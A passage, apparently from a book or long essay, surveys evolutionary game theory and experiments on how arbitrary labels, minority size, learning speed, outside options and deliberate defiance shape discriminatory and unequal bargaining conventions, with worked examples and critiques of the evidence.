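Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis tested for an advantage by comparing how often each color played hawk against the other in the last five rounds, then worked backward to find when the pattern had begun. The test treats repeated choices by the same person as independent, so a chance difference among twenty or so people is more likely to look like a real one. They acknowledge this criticism but consider the differences too large for it to matter. Results from a second version of the game, described below, support their view. In its last 11 rounds, meetings between the two colors ended in the hawk–dove outcome 81 percent of the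 time in sessions with a convention and about 6 percent of the time in color sessions without one.

The feedback may have helped, because players who see separate statistics for reds and blues after every round can hardly fail to notice that color might matter. Few people get such clear information about their own society. The experiment shows that a meaningless label can sustain a convention once people attend to it, but not that they would pick out the label for themselves.

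The earnings don't fit the theory's prediction about the losing side. In equilibrium, a third of unlabeled players would play hawk and everyone would average 67 cents. About half played hawk, and they and the other unlabeled players averaged 13 cents in sessions that began with this game and 1 cent in sessions that began with the other. In the sessions with a convention, the disadvantaged color averaged about 21 cents over all 32 rounds, slightly more than people without labels, who fought far more than they would in equilibrium. Part of the reason is that these averages include the early rounds, before the convention had formed. The advantaged color did much better in meetings with the other color. The published frequencies of play imply about 94 cents per meeting, although the payoff table gives 66.

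### Adding a way to cooperate

After 32 rounds, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis added a third option, cooperation. If both players cooperated, each got 3 dollars, more than any outcome of the old game paid. But a hawk who met a cooperator got 4 dollars and the cooperator lost 1, so cooperating was never a best reply for someone who cared only about money.

The colors responded very differently. In the last 11 of the 32 rounds of this new game, the outcomes in sessions with a convention were:

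| Who met | Both played hawk | Hawk against dove | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advantaged players | 51% | 9% | 4% |
| Two disadvantaged players | 2% | 4% | **90%** |
| One of each | 8% | 81% | 0.5% |

Players of the losing color almost always cooperated with each other, while players of the winning color fought in half of their meetings with each other. Half of all meetings were between players of the same color, so these frequencies imply that the losing color was by then earning more overall, at least $1.20 a round compared with at most about $0.80, even though the convention still favored the winning color when the two colors met.

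The order of the games also mattered. In eight other color sessions, players had the cooperative option from the start, and a convention formed in only one. When these players then played the plain hawk–dove game, a convention formed in four of the eight. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis concluded that early access to cooperation inhibits discrimination, though they note that it may only slow discrimination down.

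They interpreted the difference between the colors as a difference in what players thought was fair, but they inferred this from play and did not ask the players. They started from the economist Matthew Rabin's theory that people gain satisfaction from returning kindness, where an act is kind if it gives others more than they are entitled to. If the earlier convention taught advantaged players to expect more, they would not see an equal split as kind, while disadvantaged players, who had learned to expect little, would see it as generous and return the kindness.

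Other explanations fit about as well. The losing color may have come to see itself as a group with a common fate. Or its members may have lost the habit of playing hawk, which would leave them with an easy choice between 1 dollar each and 3 dollars each. Habit can't fully explain the cooperation, because disadvantaged players who met each other cooperated 99 percent of the time when they had predicted cooperation and 43 percent when they hadn't. The cooperation also doesn't look like an attempt to build a reputation, since it did not fall in the final round, when a reputation had no further use. But because the experiment didn't ask players about fairness, the data can't distinguish a changed sense of entitlement from group loyalty.

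### When labels fail

An experiment with a different design supports the basic mechanism. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play hawk–dove in continuous time, with payoffs accumulating over 120-second periods. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the predicted mix of hawk and dove. When the same people played the game in two populations, play moved clearly toward one side playing hawk and the other dove. The one-population and two-population equations predict this difference.

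Even a player's position in the payoff table can serve as a label. In experiments on a related game, Varoufakis had found a strong tendency toward the outcome that favors the player who chooses among the rows. In Sydney, he and Hargreaves-Heap therefore told all players that they were choosing among the rows.

Fabbri and colleagues found almost no effect of color labels. They had 474 people play hawk–dove for 30 rounds in fixed groups of six, with a new random partner from the group each round. In one version, the computer randomly made one member of each pair red and the other blue, and redrew the colors every round. Only one of the 15 groups in this version developed a clear color convention, even though a rule would have helped everyone because the colors rotated. Players would have averaged 25 tokens a round under either color rule, compared with 7.5 in the equilibrium without one.

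Players in the same experiment also coordinated using other labels. When the color went to whoever first found a hidden code, the winners tended to play hawk and the losers dove. Players who already held the 50 tokens at stake also tended to play hawk, most strongly when they had earned the tokens by moving sliders on a screen. Possession never led groups to the reverse rule, in which the holder gives way. People seem to have brought ideas about ownership and merit into the laboratory, so these labels had a meaning that a random color lacks.

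The two experiments don't establish that people coordinate on permanent colors but not on rotating ones, because they also differed in group size, payoffs and feedback. In Sydney, players saw how each color had behaved. Fabbri and colleagues showed players how the whole group had behaved, and broke down only the earnings by type. Permanence could still matter, because a person with a permanent color has only one role to learn against the other color, while a person whose color rotates has to learn both. An experiment that varied only the permanence of the label would settle the question.

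### Seeing everyone's label but one's own

In the Sydney sessions, players knew their own color. In *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games*, Laruelle and Rocha (2022) studied people who recognize the type of everyone they meet but don't know their own. An earlier paper, *Discriminating by Tagging*, took this idea from an experiment on domestic fowl. Researchers marked some of the birds, which presumably couldn't tell they were marked, and these birds received more pecks than the unmarked ones.

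Such players can treat some types differently from others, but they can't follow a rule like "reds play hawk against blues". Laruelle and Rocha proved that players can treat types differently in a symmetric equilibrium, where everybody uses the same strategy, in two-action anti-coordination games but not in coordination games. They also proved that players never distinguish more than three groups of types, however many types there are.

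The proof rests on a small inference. Let $n$ be the number of people, $x_i$ the share of type $i$, and $\alpha_i$ the probability that a player cooperates (plays dove, in hawk–dove) with someone of type $i$. A player who meets someone of type $j$ could be anyone in the population except that opponent, and is therefore slightly less likely to be a $j$. The chance that the opponent will cooperate with this player is

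$$Q_j = \frac{nA - \alpha_j}{n-1}, \qquad A = \sum_i x_i\alpha_i .$$

The better a population treats type $j$, the less cooperation a player should expect from a $j$, because the player is less likely to be one of the favored type. In an anti-coordination game, expecting less cooperation is a reason to cooperate more, so the better treatment of type $j$ reinforces itself. In a coordination game, it is a reason to cooperate less, so any difference in treatment undermines itself.

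The limit of three follows from the same formula. A player chooses at random only when both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens at a single value of $Q_j$. If players choose at random against two types, both types must therefore have the same $Q_j$, and so the same $\alpha_j$. This leaves three ways to treat a type: always cooperate, never cooperate, or cooperate with one particular probability in between. With four types, at least two must be treated the same way.

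Suppose there are ten hens, five of them marked, with $V$ at 4 and $C$ at 6 again. In one equilibrium, every hen always plays hawk against marked hens and plays dove against unmarked ones three-quarters of the time. A hen that meets an unmarked one is itself unmarked with probability 4/9, so it faces a dove with probability 4/9 × 3/4 = 1/3, and hawk and dove have the same expected payoff. A hen that meets a marked one is itself unmarked with probability 5/9, so it faces a dove about 42 percent of the time, and hawk is better. Unmarked hens average about 2.33 per meeting and marked hens about −0.58. The marked hens do even worse than the hens that played dove when the label was known, because they don't know that they should retreat.

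The incentive behind this shrinks quickly as the population grows. Among ten hens, the two chances of facing a dove differ by about 8 percentage points. Among 10,000, with half of them marked, they would differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The limit of three arises because there are two actions and one point of indifference between them. Laruelle and Rocha also suggest a link between this limit and the small number of items that people can hold in working memory, but the proof doesn't assume any limit on memory.

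The result for coordination games depends on players not knowing their own type. Players who know both their own color and the other player's can follow a rule such as "greet your own color one way and the other color another way", and each does best by following it as long as the others do. That rule treats people differently but need not leave anyone worse off. In hawk–dove, any rule that two colors can settle on when they meet gives the whole prize to one of them.

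## Minority size and learning speed: the cultural Red King effect

In the color-card sessions in Sydney and the tagged runs of Axtell and colleagues, the two groups were the same size, so starting points and chance decided which one came out ahead. When one group is much smaller, its members meet outsiders far more often than members of the larger group, so they learn sooner how to deal with outsiders. In many bargaining models, this faster learning makes the smaller group more likely to get the smaller share. Philosophers call this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology.

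### Fast and slow species

Biologists had long assumed that when two species evolve in response to each other, the faster one has the advantage. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argued that the slower species is instead likely to get the larger share in mutualisms, where both species gain from a relationship but have to divide the benefits.

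The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) gives the example of ants that protect certain butterfly caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary food the caterpillars produce. Whenever some ants evolve to look for a better deal elsewhere, the caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. The species that evolves faster gives in to such pressure sooner.

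In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) borrows a comparison from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. The comparison is loose, since the driver gives up control on purpose, while a slow species fails to adapt in time.

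### Unequal contact

Bruner (2017) pointed out in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that group size alone can make two human groups learn at different speeds. Suppose 20 percent of a population is yellow, the rest is green, and people meet at random. A yellow meets greens 80 percent of the time and a green meets yellows 20 percent of the time, so each yellow learns about greens four times as fast as each green learns about yellows.

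Yellows still meet greens four times as often as greens meet yellows when both groups favor their own kind equally. If everyone avoids a fifth of the mixed meetings they would otherwise have had, yellows meet greens 64 percent of the time and greens meet yellows 16 percent of the time. In Bruner's simulations with a 1 percent minority, in-group preference did not noticeably change how often the minority ended up with the smaller share. It did raise the minority's average payoff under that convention, because fewer of its meetings were with the majority.

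If $p$ is the minority's share of the population, the ratio is $(1-p)/p$. It is 99 for a minority of 1 percent and can be even higher for people who belong to two minorities.

### A worked example

Suppose people can make only a high demand $H$ or a low demand $L$, which add up to a pie of 10. Let $x$ be the share of the minority that asks the majority for $H$, and $y$ the share of the majority that asks the minority for $H$. A high demand succeeds only against someone who asks for $L$, so it earns a minority member $H(1-y)$ on average. A low demand always earns $L$. If one leaves out how people treat their own group, the replicator equations are

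$$\dot{x} = (1-p)\,x(1-x)\,[H(1-y)-L], \qquad \dot{y} = p\,y(1-y)\,[H(1-x)-L].$$

The factors $1-p$ and $p$ are the two contact rates. They appear because a demand that people rarely get to make has little effect on their overall success, so it spreads or dies out slowly.

With a minority of 20 percent and half of each group asking for $H$ at the start, the equations give the following results:

| | $H$ = 6, $L$ = 4 | $H$ = 8, $L$ = 2 |
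|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of the high demand at the start | 3 | 4 |
| Payoff of the low demand | 4 | 2 |
| Both groups first move toward | the low demand | the high demand |
| The majority turns around when | fewer than 1/3 of the minority ask for 6 | more than 3/4 of the minority ask for 8 |
| Share of the majority asking for $H$ at that point | 48% | 54% |
| Final convention | minority gets 4, majority 6 | **minority gets 8, majority 2** |

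The first case produces the cultural Red King effect. Asking for 4 is the better choice against an undecided opponent, so both groups start shifting toward 4, but the minority changes four times as fast. By the time only a third of its members still ask for 6, the majority has barely moved. From then on, asking for 6 is the better choice for the majority, because so many minority members will settle for 4. As more of the majority ask for 6, the minority has even more reason to ask for 4.

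In the second case, a low demand brings so little that both groups start by asking for more. The minority again settles first, and this time the majority has to accommodate it by asking for less. This is the cultural Red Queen effect. In both cases, the fast learners are first to adopt whichever demand, low or high, works best against people who haven't settled yet, and the slower group then adapts to them.

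For this starting point, the Red King effect occurs when $L$ is greater than $H/2$, and the Red Queen effect when it is smaller. With a pie of 10, the threshold is a low demand of about 3.33.

### From one starting point to all of them

Real populations may not start with an even split, so modelers usually draw many starting points at random and report what proportion lie in each convention's basin of attraction. These proportions show how likely each convention is to emerge from a random starting point, but they can't be used to predict which one a particular society will adopt.

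*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates Bergstrom and Lachmann's result for a game in which two species get 2 and 1 when they coordinate, and $k$ each when both accommodate. The slower species has the larger basin when $k$ is above 1, and the faster one does when $k$ is below 1. This boundary between the two effects is equivalent to $L = H/2$, because only the differences between a player's payoffs matter in the replicator equations.

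The two-demand equations also show how strong the effect can be. Along any path, the quantity

$$p\,G(x) - (1-p)\,G(y), \qquad G(z) = (H-L)\ln z + L\ln(1-z),$$

stays constant, so one can calculate where the boundary between the basins runs. With demands of 6 and 4 and a minority of 20 percent, the majority ends up with 6 from about 57 percent of starting points. That is a fairly small shift from the 50 percent it would have with equal groups. It can't exceed two-thirds, however small the minority is. A tiny minority has fully adjusted before the majority moves at all, and its best reply is 4 whenever more than a third of the majority starts out asking for 6. O'Connor notes that the effect has an upper limit of this kind in replicator models generally.

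Bruner's main simulations allowed demands of 4, 5 and 6, so the groups could share equally. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60 percent of runs ended in equal sharing between them, and each group got the larger share in about half of the rest. When the minority made up 1 percent of the population, it ended up with 4 in about 62 percent of runs and with 6 in fewer than 7 percent. Much of the majority's gain therefore came from a decline in equal sharing.

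The 62 percent figure follows from assuming that every mix of the three demands is equally likely in the majority at the start. Under that assumption, 4 is the best reply to about 62 percent of the mixes and 6 is the best reply to about 8 percent. Demanding 5 yields less on average than demanding 4 once more than a fifth of the majority demands 6. The result therefore depends on how modelers choose the starting mixes. A real majority that mostly began with equal demands would teach a small minority to make them too.

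### Agents that learn from memory

The results above all come from the replicator dynamics. Bruner found no Red King effect when people instead made the best reply to the population's current behavior. The same fraction of each group then reconsiders in every round, and everyone responds to how the whole other group behaves, so more frequent contact with the other group doesn't make a group adapt faster.

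O'Connor found that the effect returns when best-reply learners know only what they have experienced themselves. The study used Axtell and colleagues' model, but the agents made no mistakes and the groups differed in size. Agents began with empty memories and made their first demand at random. The populations had 10, 20 or 100 members, the larger group made up 50 to 90 percent of each population, and memories held 2 to 20 encounters.

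The majority had the advantage when the low demand $L$ was 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, and the minority had it when $L$ was 1 or 2. The advantage switches at a lower value of $L$ than in the two-demand game, probably because players now have a third option. If a third of opponents make each demand, asking for $H$ yields $H/3$ on average, which is less than $L$ when $L$ exceeds 2.5.

The two effects also differed in size. With a low demand of 4.5, the majority was nearly certain to get the larger share at some settings, so the limit in the replicator models did not apply. With a low demand of 2, the most unequal case, equal sharing was always the most common outcome, and the minority's advantage was slight. This difference makes the Red King effect more important, but the strongest result concerns a split of 55 to 45.

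O'Connor then added features that seem realistic, and most of them worked against minorities:

- **Risk aversion.** Agents valued each additional unit less than the one before, using the utility function $u(x) = 3\ln(x+1)$. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, asking for 8 against evenly mixed opponents brings 2.67 units on average, compared with 2 for asking for 2. In utility, the order reverses, to 2.2 against 3.3. A game that had favored the minority now favored the majority. The same happened in a game with nine possible demands.
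- **In-group preference.** Agents who had never met an outsider asked for the high share with some probability and otherwise chose at random. In a population of 20 with a 90 percent majority and a low demand of 3, raising this probability increased the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20 to about 85 percent. With a low demand of 2, the minority's advantage turned into a disadvantage.
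- **Existing discriminatory norms.** At first meetings, some majority members asked for the high share and some minority members for the low one. This strengthened the Red King effect and reversed the Red Queen effect.
- **Networks.** In work with the philosopher Hannah Rubin, agents bargained only with the people they were linked to. Each minority member had more links to outsiders on average than each majority member did. Minorities more often ended up with the low share when it was above 3, and no Red Queen effect appeared, because populations with lower values mostly settled on equal sharing.

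The result for in-group preference is more informative about first meetings than the result for existing norms. Both groups started out equally hostile, so the majority's gain must come from the difference in contact. With existing norms, the majority starts with an advantage unrelated to learning speed, so some of its later advantage would exist even if both groups learned equally fast.

Groups can also differ in learning speed without differing in size. O'Connor connects the effect to Young's 1993 bargaining model, in which the group whose members draw on fewer past encounters gets less in the long run because they react more readily to the other side's mistakes. The economist Edoardo Gallo derived a similar result for groups with fewer network connections. In Gallo's laboratory experiment, such groups did worse on average.

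### A test with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. They ran ten sessions on the online labor platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. In each 100-round session, they assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority. People bargained only with members of the other group, so each minority member played in every round and each majority member in about 33.

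The players chose between 4 and 6, with the same payoffs as in the worked example. The experimenters left out 5 because people in lab experiments tend to choose equal splits. They did not tell the players that there were groups. Each player received 7 dollars plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds. A simulation fitted to this design predicted that the majority would gain the advantage in 65 percent of runs.

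In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, minority members chose it 69 percent of the time and majority members 50 percent. Based on the frequencies in each session, minority members were then averaging about $3.80 per bargain and majority members about $4.20. The gap was much smaller than under a complete convention, where minority members would get $4 and majority members $6. Even in sessions where the minority nearly always chose 4, majority members did not always take advantage. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some were uncomfortable getting more than the other player, or preferred the safe choice.

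The statistical evidence is suggestive at best. The p-value was 0.04 for the difference of 19 percentage points and 0.027 for the increase between the first and last 20 rounds. Mohseni and colleagues put the power of the main test at 0.58, so an experiment of this size would miss a true effect this large about four times in ten. Their reported mean and variance give a p-value of 0.04 only in a one-sided test, which is consistent with their directional hypothesis. A two-sided test would give about 0.08 on those figures, but just under 0.05 on the published session data, which have a slightly higher average. Minority members chose 4 more often in 9 of the 14 sessions, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five.

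The result could also have another explanation, because by the end minority members had played three times as many rounds as majority members. If people grow more cautious with practice, or get tired of ending up with nothing, the minority would choose 4 more often even if neither group had adapted to the other. Comparing the groups after the same number of bargains could help separate the two explanations. Because the players didn't know about the groups, the experiment tests the effect of unequal contact, but not whether people learn separately about each social category, as the models also assume.

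Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, considers three defenses of the Red King models: that they resemble real societies in structure, that experiments confirm them, and that they show how discrimination could arise. Feiten concludes that none of these strongly supports the models in their present form. This seems right at least for the experimental evidence, which consists of one small study with a borderline result.

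### When the advantage disappears or reverses

Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, studied the effect in the hawk–dove game, where the losing side gets nothing. Their simulations had 200 agents, who remembered all their encounters with the other group and made the best reply. The prize $V$ was always 10, and the cost of a fight $C$ ranged from about 11 to 100. They also varied what agents did at their first meeting with an outsider, when they had nothing to go on. The group that more often ended up as hawks was:

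| First move | Costly fights ($V/C$ below 0.5) | Cheap fights ($V/C$ above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk with probability $V/C$ | majority | minority |
| Hawk half the time | majority | minority |
| Best reply to an opponent expected to play hawk half the time | **minority** | **majority** |
| Always hawk | majority | majority |
| Always dove | minority | minority |

The second row follows the same logic as the two-demand example. When half of all opponents play hawk and fights are costly, dove is the best reply, and the minority learns this first. In the hawk–dove example with a prize of 4 and a cost of 6, $V/C$ is two-thirds, so this rule would favor the minority.

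The third row shows how easily the result can change. These agents expect their opponents to behave as agents in the second row do, and they respond to that expectation from the first meeting. If fights are costly, everyone starts by playing dove. The minority is first to learn that its opponents are playing dove, and switches to hawk. The first move made no difference only at the highest and lowest costs. The majority had the advantage under all five rules when a fight cost ten times the prize, and the minority had it when a fight cost only slightly more than the prize.

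This sensitivity makes the models hard to apply to history, because there is usually no record of what people expected of each other when two groups first met. In simulations by Amadae and Watts, each group would have done better if it had opened more aggressively, and if both became more aggressive by the same amount, the majority generally gained more. They suggest this could be one reason hostility to outsiders has historically benefited groups.

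The kind of game matters as well. Bruner also simulated two groups that want to meet in the same place but prefer different places. A minority of 5 percent got its preferred place in over 64 percent of runs. The minority's best reply is to go to its favorite place unless a large part of the majority starts out going to the other one. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) reports that in biological models, rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can turn one effect into the other. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* includes a case in which the slower-evolving species has the advantage when individuals interact in pairs, but the faster-evolving one does when five interact at once.

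The effect also requires people to recognize each other's group. With a minority of 25 percent, Bruner found that the minority's disadvantage persisted only if people identified the other's group correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Below that accuracy, equal sharing became overwhelmingly likely. The effect is therefore more plausible for categories that people can usually recognize at sight than for those that are easy to mistake or conceal.

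Nearly all these results describe which convention a population reaches first. Veller and colleagues also studied much longer periods, in which rare mutations can move two species from one convention to another. In the games where slower evolution helps at first, its benefit disappears in the long run if the species is slow because of long generations. It becomes a disadvantage if the species is slow because its population is small or because natural selection acts weakly on it. These results don't apply directly to social minorities, which have small populations but also more at stake in how the groups treat each other, and these two factors have opposite effects. Young's result about short memories also concerns the very long run, where the more reactive group still gets less.

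## Outside options and power

In the cases so far, both groups lost the same amount when bargaining failed. Often, though, one side has savings, another offer or family support, and so loses less. In Nash's theory of bargaining between two rational people, that side gets more. As LaCroix and O'Connor explain, his solution is the division that maximizes $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' payoffs and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their outside options. With a pie of 10 and outside options of 3 and 0, the first player gets 6.5. People who follow conventions don't calculate this product, so a better outside option can affect their shares only by changing what each group learns to demand.

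### Why people with a fallback hold out

Suppose again that people can ask for 6 or 4 out of 10, and that members of one group get $d$ when a bargain fails, while members of the other get nothing. Let $q$ be the share of the other group that asks for 6. Asking for 4 always yields 4, and asking for 6 yields $6(1-q) + dq$ on average. The high demand is better when

$$q < \frac{6-4}{6-d}.$$

As $d$ rises, people keep asking for 6 against more and more opponents who do the same. The last column below gives the resulting basin of attraction under the two-group replicator equations, for groups of equal size:

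| Outside option $d$ | Asking for 6 is better if fewer than this share of the others do | Starting points from which this group ends up with 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 63% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 73% |
| just below 4 | almost all | 90% |

In the Red King example, where half of each group started out asking for 6, both groups first shifted toward 4. If one group has an outside option of 3, its members average 4.5 by asking for 6, so they move toward 6 while the other group moves toward 4. If the outside option is above 4, the powerful group never does best by asking for 4, so the only convention that can last is the one in which it gets 6. If the option is below 4, either convention can last, and the option only changes how likely each one is. Even when it is just below 4, the powerful group ends up with the smaller share from about a tenth of starting points, where few of its own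 members and many of the other group's begin by asking for 6.

Power can also be the ability to make failure worse for the other side, which is how Nash interpreted outside options in 1953. If the weaker group loses 2 when a bargain fails, instead of losing nothing, its members give in once a quarter, rather than a third, of their opponents ask for 6.

Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, modeled three forms of power, using the academic hierarchy as their example. O'Connor's essay *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* describes them:

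- **A better result when bargaining fails.** An established professor can shrug off a failed collaboration that could end a graduate student's career.
- **A higher background payoff.** The professor has other projects under way, whatever happens to this one.
- **A better alternative to bargaining at all.** The professor may gain more from working alone.

All three forms favored the more powerful group. The first two made it more likely to get the larger share, and the third made it less likely to end up with a poor one. O'Connor attributes the effect of the first form to slow adjustment. If everyone in the other group asks for 6, a person with an outside option of 3 who also asks for 6 gets 3, only 1 less than by asking for 4. Without the outside option, the difference is 4, so the low demand spreads four times as fast. The slower group benefits, as in the Red King effect, but here it is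 slow because its members lose little when they ask for too much, not because they rarely meet the other group.

The second form, a background payoff, has no effect in the replicator equations used so far, because it adds the same amount to every demand's payoff. But it slows learning in a common step-by-step version, which multiplies each demand's share by its payoff divided by the group average. The share of a demand that earns 4 when the average is 3 grows by a third in one step. If everyone in the group also has a steady income of 10, it grows by only a thirteenth. In that version, a background payoff should help mainly in games where slow learning is an advantage.

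Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to power in roughly this way. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining*, people demanded more when they had a better chance of winning the conflict that would follow a disagreement. But their demands rose less steeply with power than standard theory predicts, and many negotiations ended in conflict.

### Sharing a tag with the powerful

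Real groups contain both secure and insecure people, so LaCroix and O'Connor gave a better outside option to only a few members of one group and set everyone else's to zero. They used the best-reply rule of Axtell and colleagues, without random mistakes, in populations of 10 to 100 people divided into two equal groups.

Suppose someone remembers three opponents who asked for 6 and one who asked for 5. Asking for 4 would have earned 16 in total, and asking for 5 would have earned only 5. With an outside option of 4, asking for 5 would have earned 17, because the person would have received 4 in each of the three failed bargains. A powerful person therefore keeps asking for an equal share when others would settle for less.

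People who bargain with a powerful member of a group remember that member's demand and expect it from everyone with the same tag. In a population of ten, one powerful member made a group of five more likely to get the larger share, and the effect grew with that member's outside option. One powerful member had less effect in a larger population, but four in a population of 40 had a stronger effect than one in a population of ten. The other members of the group gained too, although their outside options were no better than those of the people they bargained with.

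The same process can hurt powerful people who belong to the disadvantaged group. In another version of the model, LaCroix and O'Connor drew each person's outside option at random, around an average of 3 in one group and 2 in the other. The first group still tended to do better, and some people in the second group got the smaller share from opponents whose outside options were worse than their own. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this to the case of Viola Desmond, a prominent member of Nova Scotia's Black community. In 1946, a theater had her removed by force from its unofficial whites-only section, and a court convicted her of not paying theater tax. Her case shows that personal standing may not protect someone from a rule about their group. But she faced force and a conviction, while people in the model can only lose the deal.

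Ordinary members of the powerful group can still gain when agents know each other as individuals. LaCroix and O'Connor gave each agent a separate memory for every partner, and agents used their general experience only to fill the gaps with partners they hardly knew. In larger populations, the ordinary members did almost as well as the powerful ones. In another version, agents met at random for a while and then stayed with one partner. When the random meetings lasted 100 rounds and the outside option was 4.5, 90 percent of the powerful members ended up asking for the high share. So did 31 percent of the others in their group, about twice as many as without any difference in power. When agents had fixed partners from the start, only the powerful members gained.

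A group can gain an advantage when its powerful members are more visible, even if they are no more numerous than the other group's. When both groups had four powerful members out of 20, but those of one group were met twice as often, that group gained the advantage. In these models, the advantage depends on how much of the other side's experience comes from powerful people, which reflects how often they are met as well as how many there are.

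### Advantages that build on each other

A group that gets more now can save more, and so have more to fall back on later. O'Connor describes models with this feedback. In them, one group always ended up with a lasting advantage, and a group that started with more power was very likely to keep it.

The table above shows how the loop works. Suppose two equal groups settle one convention after another, starting with pay and then land. If the outcomes were independent, neither group would be likely to win nearly all of them. But if winning the first raises a group's outside option from 0 to 2, its chance of winning the second is 63 percent. If a second win raises the option to 3, its chance of winning the third is 73 percent.

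The loop works only if a larger share improves the outside option. For example, landowners who need workers at harvest time may be much richer than the workers and still lose heavily if the two sides fail to agree.

Wealth inequality can also persist without any difference in outside options. In Oliveira (2023), *The emergence of social inequality*, agents learn by trial and error how much to ask of their neighbors in a network. Two agents bargain over a pie equal to their combined wealth. An agent's past success determines its wealth, and so affects the size of its later pies. Inequality persisted in the hierarchical networks, where the rich mostly bargain with the rich and the poor with the poor. This can happen even when agents split their pies equally. Two agents with wealth 3 get 3 each, while two with wealth 1 get 1 each. An equal split between a rich and a poor agent would give both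 2, so separation helps preserve the gap. Oliveira also found, to his surprise, that social mobility made the class system more robust.

In *Poor Rationality*, Klein and Marx propose an information feedback loop. In their simulations, what agents learn depends on the strategies they choose, and poorer agents come to misjudge what they could gain from riskier strategies. If they rarely try those strategies, they have little chance to correct the error.

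### Defying a convention on purpose

In the model of Axtell and colleagues, conventions collapse when enough people make random mistakes at about the same time. Bowles and Naidu (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Class Structures*, objected that strikers and protesters don't deviate by accident. They assumed that people deviate only toward a convention that would benefit their own group if enough others joined in. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, extended the model to cover the full range from random to fully deliberate deviation.

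Both papers use a "contract game" between rich and poor. Suppose the unequal contract pays the rich person 70 and the poor person 30, and the equal one pays both 50. If the two insist on different contracts, both get nothing. Under the unequal convention, a rich person does better by offering the equal contract once more than seven-twelfths of the poor insist on it. Similar calculations give the smallest number of people who must deviate at once to overturn each convention, when there are 100 rich people:

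| | 100 poor people | 200 poor people |
|---|---|---|
| Blind mistakes, to end the unequal convention | 38 rich | 38 rich |
| Blind mistakes, to end the equal convention | 42 poor | 63 rich |
| Deliberate defiance, to end the unequal convention | 59 poor | **117 poor** |
| Deliberate defiance, to end the equal convention | 63 rich | **63 rich** |

If people depart from conventions only by blind mistake, the unequal convention usually ends because rich people accidentally offer terms that cost them money. The equal convention is then more durable, and a larger poor population makes it even more so. If departures are deliberate acts of defiance, the poor have to end the unequal convention themselves, which is harder when there are more of them. For these payoffs, the unequal convention becomes stochastically stable once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 7 percent.

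A small elite is more likely than a larger group of poor people to have a large fraction of its members defy the convention at once, even if each of them is no more rebellious than a poor person. If each person has a 10 percent chance of defying the convention at a given moment, the chance that at least six out of ten do so together is about one in 6,800, compared with about one in 17 million for at least 12 out of 20.

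Deviation doesn't have to be entirely deliberate for this to happen. Hwang and colleagues let people deviate toward the contract that favors their group with probability ε and toward the other with probability $\varepsilon^{\iota}$. At ι = 1, deviations are blind, meaning that both kinds are equally likely. With the payoffs above, the unequal convention can be stochastically stable when ι exceeds 5/3. In a laboratory experiment by Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary, which Hwang and colleagues cite, people deviated 20.85 percent of the time when the best reply was the option they liked less, and 2.25 percent of the time when it was the one they preferred. These rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4. The theory concerns much rarer deviations, but the experiment is good evidence against treating deviations as blind.

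If an unequal contract pays the rich 90 and the poor 10, the rich have little hope of imposing it on an equal society, because the poor give up almost nothing by refusing. It takes 83 percent of the rich to establish this contract but only 64 percent of the poor to end it. Very unequal contracts are thus fragile when the classes are the same size, but this result reverses if the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 30 percent. The same pattern holds for a wasteful contract that pays 60 and 20, with a threshold of about 31 percent.

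Most subordinate classes outnumber their elites by far more than that, so the basic model easily explains lasting inequality but does little to explain why some unequal conventions are mild or disappear. Bowles and Naidu partly address this by letting defiance increase with inequality. If it increases steeply enough, the equal convention is again more durable, and a government that serves the rich may tax them to keep the poor from rebelling.

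They also find that unequal conventions can last longer when the upper class is hard to enter, which keeps the lower class large, and when information is unequal. If villagers know only how a few local landlords behave, a handful of landlords who demand harsher terms can convince them that the convention has changed, while landlords who hear from many villages are harder to sway. Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect in networks where the poor deal mostly with people nearby and the elite has wider connections. The later version of their paper, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), applies the model to low-wage conventions that employers can maintain through their power over wages.

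In the model of Hwang and colleagues, as in that of Axtell and colleagues, people deviate independently of each other, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably correlated. A union can call thousands of workers out on strike on the same day, which would remove much of the statistical disadvantage of a large group.

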